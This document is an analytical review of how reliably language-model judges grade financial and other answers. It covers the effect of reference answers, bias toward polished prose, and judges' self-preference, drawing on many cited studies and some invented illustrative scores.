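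Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which differs between the two groups of questions. GPT-4o's higher kappa on questions it can't answer (0.81, versus 0.59 on those it can) therefore doesn't show that it judges those questions better. By F1, GPT-4o with a human reference did about equally well on both groups (0.86 and 0.84). Comparing different references on the same answers avoids this problem because the mix stays the same.

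Choosing between a right and a wrong answer was easier than grading one answer alone, but GPT-4o's kappa without a reference still fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on those it couldn't. Judges also passed more wrong answers when they had written those answers themselves.

Some of the agreement between the judges and the human graders comes from their using the same reference answers, which the humans were told to treat as correct. If a reference answer is wrong, the judges and the humans will share the mistake. The analysts verified their answers, but small errors remained. In one example, about a loan-to-value ratio, the reference answer divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gets 33.24% instead of 33.26%. Both round to 33%, so the error would hardly change a verdict.

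### References that are subtly wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also had people edit the human references to give a wrong final answer while keeping the original style. They used all five judges to compare these edited references with other references on the questions that GPT-4o could answer.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by humans | 0.61 |
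| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A slightly wrong reference was much worse than no reference because it made the judges too harsh, and they rejected many correct answers. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, presumably because it contained nothing an answer could contradict.

GPT-4o's verified reference answers did nearly as well as the human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that correctness matters more than human authorship. A bank could therefore have a model draft the reference answers and pay analysts only to check them, though the 15 faulty answers in MT-Bench show that the checking is necessary.

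Judges don't always follow the reference. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed out the conflict and passed the correct answer. That was the right verdict, but a judge may also overrule a reference that is correct. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct name in a reference with a wrong one and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In finance, scores could be unreliable for this reason when an accounting standard has changed since the judge was trained, or when a firm has its own convention for a ratio.

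### Newer judges have the same weakness

All five judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. In *When the Judge is Wrong*, Sudjianto and Lau tested a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 454 questions about five types of financial report. They checked the answer key against a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts and the relations between them, so that it didn't depend on another language model's output.

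| What the judge had | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, strict judge | 7.1% |
| Correct answer, lenient judge | 12.0% |
| Full source document, no correct answer | 31.7% |
| No correct answer or document | 40.4% |

The source document helped the judge much less than the correct answer did. With only the document, the judge accepted 75% of wrong answers to questions about thresholds and 39% of those involving a computation. Its errors leaned toward approval. Both rates are above its overall error rate of 27.8%, which averages over right and wrong answers, so it must have rejected less than 27.8% of the right ones. The questions were about specific facts, though, and their answers left less room for polish than a memo does. Sudjianto and Lau also present graph-based verification as the necessary alternative on the website of a firm that promotes it, so an independent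 replication would be valuable.

Evidence about a current frontier judge comes from outside finance. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. A program had computed the answer key from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.98 when given the key and 0.56 without it. For questions that compared materials or asked about trends over several years, its kappa without the key was at most 0.09. Without the key, two small Qwen3 judges reached only about 0.1 across all questions, so a stronger judge does reduce the problem, at least for some questions.

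Giving Opus 5.5 up to eight passages from the research literature raised its kappa only to 0.58. A median over hundreds of devices can't be found in any eight passages. Showing the judge the evidence helps far more when that evidence fits into a document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims, with and without the source, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Without the source, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

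This may explain a more favourable result from finance. *FinReflectKG* is a collection of facts from the filings of S&P 100 companies, each linked to the passage it came from. The judge used to evaluate it must give its verdict before justifying it, and has explicit controls against leniency and wordiness. The researchers conclude that such a judge is a reliable and cheaper alternative to human annotation. But checking one fact against one passage is much easier than verifying a valuation, where the evidence may be spread over several years of accounts and the result depends on a chain of calculations.

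### Low agreement isn't always leniency

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found that judges tended to give incorrect answers too much credit in experiments in three languages. Adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. In a subset compared with human labels, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the humans. Sudjianto and Lau found errors in the same direction in financial documents.

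Opus 5.5 behaved differently on the solar-cell questions. Without the key, it accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones. Because wrong answers were far more common, these errors nearly cancelled out, and it estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 23.0%, compared with a true figure of 20.4%. Its agreement fell sharply, but it was only slightly lenient on average.

A judge can also be much too harsh when it has no source to check against. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in news summaries without showing it the articles, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences. The instruction to look for errors probably contributed to this.

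Judges that are given a reference answer are often too strict. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 565 questions about US company filings, each with an expert's answer. GPT-4o scores every response against this answer five times, giving 2 for correct, 1 for partly correct and 0 for incorrect. A response gets a final 2 if its five scores total at least 6, so one 2 and four 1s are enough.

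Financial experts independently graded 124 of the responses. When the panel gave a response the top score, the experts agreed 90.5% of the time. The panel gave the top score to 80% of the responses that the experts did. It therefore awarded about 12% fewer top scores than the experts (0.80 / 0.905 ≈ 0.88), despite its forgiving rule. Part of this gap arises because the researchers combined a mix of 1s and 2s from the experts into a 2. Across all three grades, the panel matched the experts 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a single GPT-4o verdict.

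The researchers chose questions on which several automated judges had disagreed, so agreement on the full benchmark is probably higher. But they set the panel's cut-offs using the same 124 responses, so its advantage over a single verdict may be smaller on new responses. The choice of model mattered more. With GPT-4o-mini, the panel gave half as many top scores as the experts did, and with Llama 3.3 it gave about 7% more than the experts.

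*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, also found that its judge was harsher than human graders. The judge rejected 15% of the answers they accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer. The CFA judge, which also had reference answers, may have been harsher than the human examiner for the same reason.

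### Does appearance fill the gap?

The usual explanation for leniency is that a judge relies on appearance when it can't check the substance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* similarly suggests that judges without a reference default to generous ratings because most responses seem strong in isolation.

Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. This was wrong, because one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the careful, fluent reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the reply once it could read that passage.

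If analysts who write carefully also tend to calculate carefully, a polished report is more likely to be right, and a judge with no better evidence should take the polish into account. Polish is weaker evidence when a language model wrote the report, because models can write fluently about a calculation they have got wrong.

Some of the solar-cell results suggest that the judges relied on appearance. One system answered from memory without consulting any research and was right only 4.2% of the time. Without the answer key, the Qwen3-14B judge accepted 68% of its wrong answers and ranked it first among six systems. Opus 5.5 accepted 47% of the wrong answers from a system that queried a database, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched the literature. The database answers may have seemed more exact. They may also have been closer to the truth, since some of the errors were subtle,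 such as calculating a mean instead of a median. Han and colleagues didn't hold the content fixed while changing the style, so their results can't separate these explanations.

A judge may instead rely on its own answer to the question and pass responses that share its mistakes, whether plain or polished. This fits *No Free Labels* well, where agreement depended heavily on whether the judge could answer the question correctly. Kumar and colleagues also found a hint of this. A judge without the source flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given both the question and the answer, compared with 20% when it was given only the answer. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and use it as a reference, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

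*RealMath-Eval* took 72 student math solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the logic. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them, so untidy presentation explains few of those errors. But students' solutions are usually less polished than a model's, so the result is weak evidence about whether polish would hide a mistake in an investment memo.

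The labelled answers in VERDICTS would suit a direct test. Researchers could write a plain and a polished version of each wrong answer, without changing any claim, and have a judge grade both with and without a correct reference. Because only the style varies, the test would measure the bonus for polish, *b*. It would also show whether *b* grows when the reference is missing, as it should if the judge relies on appearance when it can't check the answer. For example, a judge might pass 5% of both versions with a reference, but 30% of the plain answers and 50% of the polished ones without it. That would mean polish was influencing the judge more when it had no reference. If it instead passed 40% of both versions without a reference, the judge would be unreliable for some other reason. The studies of missing references described here report agreement and error rates, but none ran this comparison.

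### A lease calculation and an investment thesis

A reference answer is most useful when a question has one right answer. In an example from BFF-Bench, a business leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 at the end, and the question asks how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. The international lease standard, IFRS 16, permits a business to spread the cost of a low-value lease evenly over the lease period:

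Cost per year = (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000)/2 = $10,500

Expense for nine months of 2023 = 10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875

The business has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, so it records the other $4,875 as owed. A confident answer that reports an expense of $3,000 for the period is wrong because it counts only the cash paid. A judge given the correct expense of $7,875 can catch this error without having to apply the accounting standard.

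Even this question can have more than one defensible answer. IFRS 16 permits the simplified treatment but doesn't require it, so a business could instead record the lease as an asset and a liability. The first part of the conversation asks about low-value leases, which makes the expected treatment clear. A judge that sees only the second part and the reference could fail an answer that an accountant would defend.

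An investment thesis, the argument for buying or selling a company's shares, allows much more variation. One analyst may recommend a company because it can raise prices and another because it can cut costs, but a reference thesis contains only one of these arguments.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much such a reference can hurt a judge's accuracy on news summaries, where many different versions are acceptable. A judge given the article wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. Adding a good human-written summary as a reference raised this to 70% and lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The researchers believe the judge treated true sentences as unsupported when the reference left them out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference instead raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct answer there repeats the reference.

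The news result comes from one judge and one set of articles, but a reference thesis could easily lead a judge to mark down sound arguments that the reference omits. Ben Yoash and colleagues also warn that scores on their 72 "analyst insights" questions, which ask for conclusions drawn from several figures, may be less reliable because the answers are more nuanced.

A judge can still use references for the parts of a thesis that have definite answers, such as past revenue, the number of shares and the arithmetic of the valuation. It may not need the whole filing for this. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found almost as many errors as with the full source (91% against 93%) but raised slightly more false alarms. In the memo that divides $100m by 0.05, a reference value of $1,667m would expose the error in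 both the plain and polished versions, but it wouldn't help the judge decide whether the company can grow at 3% a year for ever.

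## Does polish itself raise the score?

Polish raises the scores that some model judges give, at least on general question answering. When researchers rewrite an answer without changing its claims, older and smaller judges often change their verdicts, while the best recent ones do this much less often. Nobody appears to have published this experiment on financial memos, so the answer for finance depends on partial evidence and on how well the general results transfer.

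A gap between a judge's score and the experts' score doesn't show whether polish raised the judge's score. If a judge gives the faulty, polished memo 74 and experts give it 50, the judge may have rewarded the writing, missed the error, or added 24 points to everything. The excess in *FrontierFinance* is similarly ambiguous because nobody rescored the same workbooks in a plainer form. Comparing naturally polished documents with naturally plain ones doesn't help much either, because they tend to differ in quality too. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as peer reviewers, gives this as the reason for rewriting whole papers in contrasting styles while preserving their content, length and structure.

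Comparing model judges with people can also mislead when the human ratings are noisy. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three model judges and 151 people rate answers from 25 language models. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. But the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and noise lowers a correlation. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 corrects for this and gives 0.79, so most of the apparent difference may be due to noise.

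### One memo, four scores

The short memo values a business at $1,667m in its correct version and at $2,000m in its faulty version, which divides by the wrong number. In a proper experiment, a judge scores both versions, each in plain and in polished prose. The scores here are invented for illustration.

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 86 | 8 |
| Faulty | 55 | 74 | 19 |
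| Penalty for the error | 23 | 12 | |

Polish adds 8 points to the correct memo and 19 to the faulty one, so it cuts the penalty for the error roughly in half, from 23 points to 12. Statisticians call this 11-point difference the interaction. If it were zero, polish would add the same bonus to both memos, and the judge would still penalise the error in full. The formula *q* + *a* + *b·p* assumed a single bonus *b*, but in this example *b* is larger for the faulty memo.

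The plain, correct memo still scores higher than the polished, faulty one, 78 to 74. But at a pass mark of 70, polish alone moves the faulty memo from a fail to a pass.

The polished version should change only the style of the original. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) prompted GPT-4o to change only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, and to leave every claim, number, argument and conclusion alone. It used a separate prompt to make answers about 50% longer, to separate the effect of length from that of style. The faulty version should contain a single error of known size. *FinVerBench* (2026) does this by changing one line item in a financial statement by 0.5% to 20%. The memo's 20% error is at the top of that range, and a judge that catches it in polished prose might still miss a 1% error.

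Confidence is harder to vary without changing what a memo claims. Changing "we expect growth of about 3%" to "growth will be 3%" makes the memo sound surer, but it also makes the claim stronger, and an expert might reasonably mark it down. Citing an invented authority also adds a false claim, so a judge that rewards it has failed to check a fact.

The test also has to measure whether judges notice the error. A judge that gave all four memos a score of 70 would show no bonus for polish, but it would be useless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore combines rewrites that violate the rubric, which should change the verdict, with changes to formatting, wording or length, which shouldn't.

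### What researchers have tried on financial text

Most of what this experiment needs already exists in finance. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), experts described errors they had seen in real financial documents. A language model then inserted similar errors, one fragment at a time, into documents that could exceed 32,000 words. In research reports, the model mostly inserted inconsistent dates, wrong calculations and wrong units. Like *FinVerBench*, this procedure varies the error but not the surrounding style.

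Professional-looking memos with real faults exist too. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) checked 1,440 memos that four AI agents wrote about 30 companies over 12 quarters. One memo on Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the company's earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. Adding that figure would take very little editing and produce a correct version that otherwise matches the original.

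In *Fin-Bias* (2026), language models read analysts' reports and gave the companies investment ratings. Deleting every sentence that contained a strongly subjective word improved accuracy by 2% for GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, by 0.5% for GPT-5, and by about 2 to 4 percentage points for most open models. Opinionated wording can evidently influence a model's conclusions about a company. But the models weren't grading the reports, and deleting a sentence removes its argument as well as its tone.

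The nearest experiment on judges is in *ValueBlindBench*, by Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026). They had four language models make simulated cryptocurrency trades and explain each decision. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The 1,000 ordinary explanations averaged 4.35. Another 50 were deliberately wordy, confident and wrong, and these averaged 1.44, so confidence did not earn bad reasoning a high score. But 50 terse, correct explanations scored almost as low, averaging 1.54.

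Shortness alone can't have lowered the terse explanations' scores by 2.8 points, although Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges severely penalise explanations shorter than about 60 words, whatever their substance. In their own data, 84% of the ordinary explanations that Gemini wrote were also under 60 words, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009 points. Both models must have averaged at least 4.1, given the overall average of 4.35 and the maximum of 5.

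Missing content is a more likely cause. The rules for the terse explanations banned hedging, but the rubric gives marks for handling uncertainty, as well as for position sizing and awareness of constraints. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a preference for style from a preference for complete coverage. As future work, they list paraphrases that preserve the facts and edits that reverse them.

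Other finance benchmarks mostly draw on general research when they describe this risk. *FinEval-KR* (2025) cites such research when it warns that a judge may reward clear structure even if the reasoning contains errors. *FinTradeBench* (2026) notes that plausible language can mask incorrect quantities, and gives its judge evidence labeled with dates to check answers against.

### Matched rewrites outside finance

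Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on JudgeBiasBench, a collection of matched rewrites. They started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed a stylistic feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. The table shows the percentage of each judge's originally correct choices that became wrong.

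| Judge | Appeals to authority | Attractive formatting | Assertive tone | Specific-looking detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 5.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9 | 42.2 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Prometheus 7B | 62.5 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 68.6 |

The last column covers added numbers and complex terminology, so it is the closest to financial jargon. The first three judges, all reasoning models, reversed fairly few of their correct choices in that column and the most in the formatting column. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, reversed more than half of its correct choices in every column.

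These percentages make the strong judges look worse than they are, because some verdicts changed for the better. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, which include the order of the answers and the author's gender, 384 of Claude's correct choices became wrong and 291 of its wrong choices became right. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for Prometheus.

One filtering step could hide some of the effect. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro discard any rewritten pair on which it no longer preferred the originally better answer, to remove pairs where rewriting had changed which answer was better. But the filter also removes pairs on which polish misled Gemini, and those are probably the most likely to mislead other strong judges.

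JudgeBiasBench also always adds the polish to the worse answer, so a judge that simply disliked polish would do very well. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) address this by adding cues such as fake citations, padding and emotional tone to the better answer in some tests and to the worse one in others. They use tests from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judges' biases, to compare seven ordinary model judges with eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

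Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice to measure how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. If a fake citation changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repetition alone changes 4%, the excess is 8 percentage points. They call a judge biased on a test only if the 95% confidence interval for the excess lies entirely above 5 percentage points.

By this standard, every typed decision model was biased on three to eight of the twelve tests. They were more biased than the five ordinary judges from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Emotional tone affected the decision models most. When the better answer took on a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in that test were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so the result shows that tone can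 outweigh clarity but not whether it can hide an error. Most of the tests mainly changed verdicts that the decision model had been unsure about, so polish probably matters most when two memos are close in quality or the judge can't check them.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) varied style and substance together in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took research ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Four of these match the four memos: a plain version, an overconfident one, one with a logical flaw, and one that was both overconfident and flawed. The headline results pool many versions, so they don't show how much the overconfidence reduced the penalty for the flaw.

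The judges scored the idea with better substance higher in only 50.4% of pairs. When the better idea was in plain prose and the weaker one had persuasive packaging, they scored the better idea higher in 55.4% of pairs. Both figures count ties as failures, so a coin toss is not quite the right comparison. But if packaging had determined the scores, the second figure should have been lower than the first. The two sets of pairs differ, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that the judges' main problem was recognising substance at all, which fits the second half of the paper's title better than the first.

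Ji and colleagues also report a style bias index, which averages only the size of the score changes, so it doesn't show whether a style raises or lowers the score. When they added a module that identifies an idea's style and warns the judge about it, the index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, but the two success rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%.

An explanation may sway a judge more than persuasive wording does. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text, which rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation was included. The drop was 12.5 points when the explanation was written to persuade, so the persuasive wording added nothing on average. Explanations add claims, so they don't count as polish here. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers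 more often when an explanation was included.

### Training a judge to resist polish

Zhou and colleagues tried to train a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to resist the bias. They had GPT-4o write plausible answers that contained subtle errors and emphasized one feature, such as a confident tone. GPT-4o then compared each with the good answer to the same question and discarded the 11.9% that were not worse. The researchers gave the judge 100 worked examples for each type of bias, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

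After training, the judge reversed 10.8% of correct choices, down from 26.9%. The same training without the specially written answers reduced the share only to 20.7%, so these answers account for about 10 of the 16 points of improvement.

But the judge may have learned to penalise polish. Training raised its accuracy from 61.4% to 77.4% on the rewritten pairs, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on the original ones. A judge that ignored polish should do about equally well on both. This one did better when the worse answer was polished, which suggests that it had come to treat polish as a sign of a bad answer. That rule worked in its training data, but it would penalise good work in a bank, where sound memos are polished too. The four-memo test would reveal this, because the judge would score the polished, correct memo below the plain, correct one.

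### Hidden states and stated reasons

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the effect of framing in a judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and changed only the framing, such as by adding a few scholarly terms, an academic-style citation or a note about the author. Seven judges scored each version from 1 to 10. Unflattering framing lowered scores sharply, while flattering framing had a narrower effect. The original answers came from strong models, so many of their scores may have had little room to rise.

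In three open models, the activations for a reframed answer differed from those for the original along a small number of directions. The researchers could add such a direction to the activations while the judge was reading:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. Adding the direction reproduced the biased scores on answers that hadn't been reframed, and subtracting it restored the normal scores on reframed ones. Random directions of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. The bias is therefore a structured response to framing, and researchers can manipulate it, although Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the only way framing affects the score.

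The same measurements also predicted which answers would lose points on three new benchmarks. The predictor had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen answer that lost points above a randomly chosen one that didn't 82% of the time. A predictor that used only the text had an AUC of about 0.63. A bank using an open model as its judge could use such a predictor to pick out memos for human review. But the predictor was trained on answers that lost points because of unflattering framing, so it may not detect undeserved points for polish.

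A judge's written explanation is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older extraction program. The judges saw correct labels, swapped labels, a credible-looking badge that carried no information, or no label at all. The texts stayed the same, so any systematic change in the verdict or the explanation came from the labels. The explanations often shifted to suit the labels. Signs of confidence and extra length also changed both the verdicts and the explanations, even when the two summaries were identical.

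A judge could therefore credit the faulty memo's 74 to rigorous analysis even if the extra points came from the prose. Asking the judge to explain its score won't show whether this happened, but scoring the plain version will.

Tapwal and colleagues had the judge first write notes on each criterion, with passages from the source as evidence. The judge then had to score from those notes alone and couldn't edit them. Judges were markedly less sensitive to irrelevant cues with this method than when simply asked for a verdict. The method may work less well against polish than against labels, because the judge still reads the polished prose while writing its notes.

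### When presentation deserves its points

The main objection to all these experiments is that clear structure is part of good financial communication, because an investment committee needs to find the recommendation, assumptions and risks quickly. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for analysing companies' sustainability reporting, grades presentation as well as how effective the analysis is. Its prompt also describes the judge as an expert who can tell material risks from superficial buzzwords. If presentation is a fair thing to grade, the 8 points that polish adds to the correct memo could be entirely fair.

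Having experts score the same four memos shows how much of the credit given for polish is deserved. The experts' scores here are also invented.

| Memo | Judge | Experts | Judge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Correct, polished | 86 | 75 | 11 |
| Faulty, plain | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Faulty, polished | 74 | 50 | 24 |

The experts add 5 points for good presentation, whether or not the valuation is right. The judge adds 8 points to the correct memo, 3 more than the experts, and 19 to the faulty one, 14 more than the experts. In total, the judge over-scores the faulty, polished memo by 24 points. It over-scores the plain version of that memo by 10, and the other 14 come from polish.

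The experts may give the two memos different bonuses. They might give the faulty memo a larger one, because a clear layout helps a colleague find the mistake, or a smaller one, because a polished memo with a wrong valuation is more likely to mislead a committee. Either is a professional judgement about presentation, and the judge's bonus can still be compared with it.

This method fails if polish also sways the experts, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may. A second method doesn't depend on the experts' view of presentation. Payzun and colleagues recommend using a judge's scores on separate qualities to diagnose problems. If the judge marks presentation and accuracy separately, polish may properly raise the presentation mark but should not change the accuracy mark. If changing only the headings and phrasing raises the accuracy mark by 6 points, those points are unearned, no matter how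 much a committee values good headings.

### From short answers to long memos

Applying the general results to investment memos assumes that judges respond to polish in a long financial document much as they do in an answer to an everyday question. Length could make over-scoring worse, because a long memo gives a judge more claims to check and more chances to miss an error. If a memo makes 40 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* also distinguishes the share of claims that are wrong from the share of memos that contain a wrong claim. A judge that finds nearly everything in order in a polished memo may still have missed an important error.

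Evidence on long documents suggests that polish is one problem among several. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) sorts the failures of judges that evaluate long research reports. In 7.7% of these failures, the judge mistook organisation, length and formatting for depth. In another 7.7%, it overlooked or tolerated missing or fictional references, often because precise-looking numbers misled it. In the largest group, 63.5%, it relied on features unrelated to the core of the rubric. Some of those features could be stylistic, so the true share for polish may be well above 7.7%.

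The choice of judge also matters. The large effects in JudgeBiasBench come mainly from small or old models, while the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested showed smaller effects. But those judges were choosing between two answers to a general question, which is easier than auditing a valuation. A bank would have to run the four-memo test on its own judge. This would take fairly few judge calls: 1,200 for 100 memos in four versions each, scored three times. People would still have to check that the rewrites preserved every claim, but if the judge scored accuracy separately, the bank could measure the effect of polish on that score without asking experts to grade all 400 texts.

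## Do judges favour work from their own model family?

Many model judges rate their own model's work more highly than other judges do. The effect is large for some judges, small for others, and occasionally reversed. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, coding and general questions. In finance, one benchmark includes expert verdicts on reports from three systems, and one study covers risk assessment in payments.

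### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge may give its own model's memos the highest marks because they are the best. To show that the judge favours them, researchers have to compare its marks with someone else's for the same memos.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, formalise this for pairwise comparison. Suppose model A judges its own answer against model B's. Let δ be the true difference in quality and *b* the bonus that A gives its own answer. A then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick A's answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge) is the gap between the two, averaged over many questions:

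DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

Nobody can observe δ, so the researchers combine the verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) into a gold verdict. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own work, with a DBG of −2.2 points, although a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

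The gold verdicts match people's preferences more closely on average than on individual questions. On 100 questions, people preferred the larger of two Llama models 63% of the time, and the gold judges preferred it 66% of the time. But people and the gold judges agreed on only 74% of the questions (a kappa of about 0.43).

DBG also rises when a judge is bad at judging. If the gold judges prefer a weak model's answer in 10% of pairs, a judge that picks at random will prefer it in 50%, which gives a DBG of 40 points without any favouritism. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had a DBG of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less prone to self-preference, but better judgement alone could produce much of the drop in DBG.

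### Expert verdicts on professional reports

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) instead compares judges with human professionals. It has 80 tasks, 20 each in finance, consulting, chemistry and physics. Professionals wrote the tasks, which they might give to a junior colleague, and about 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria for each. One finance task is to write a detailed investment memo on how the International Finance Facility for Immunisation raised money for vaccines on the capital markets. One of its criteria is whether the memo states that breaching the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Only 3% of the benchmark's criteria concern style, so polish adds little to a score directly.

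Three systems answered each task: OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The professionals marked every answer against every criterion without a language model. Two more experts repeated part of this work, and agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.91). The judge sees only the answer and one criterion, and replies yes or no.

Judges agreed with the experts much less on finance than on physics. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

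| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 85.0 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |

More reasoning didn't close the gap. When GPT-5's reasoning setting went from minimal to high, its score rose from 86.8 to 90.2 in physics but fell from 71.2 to 69.4 in finance. Physics criteria often require several steps of working, which reasoning helps with. Many finance criteria ask whether a memo makes a certain point, and the hard part may be deciding whether a loosely worded passage makes it.

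For each system, Wang and colleagues take the percentage of criteria that the judge marks as met and subtract the percentage that the experts mark as met. The bias index, which measures fairness between systems, is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest.

| Judge | Gap for o3 | Gap for DeepSeek-R1 | Gap for Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
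| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |

GPT-4.1 is about equally lenient to all three systems, so it could reverse the experts' ranking only for systems less than a point apart. Claude Sonnet 4 is strict, but more so with Grok 4 than with DeepSeek-R1. It could place DeepSeek-R1 above Grok 4 even if the experts scored Grok 4 almost 5 points higher.

Claude's unevenness can't be self-preference, because Anthropic made none of the three systems. The index detects uneven treatment whatever its cause. The three systems' own behaviour as judges is better evidence on self-preference, and only o3 favoured itself most. At high reasoning effort, o3 had a gap of +2.0 for its own reports and +0.5 and +0.8 for the others, so its own gap was little more than a point above the next largest. Grok 4 was most generous to DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1, a harsh judge, was least harsh to Grok 4.

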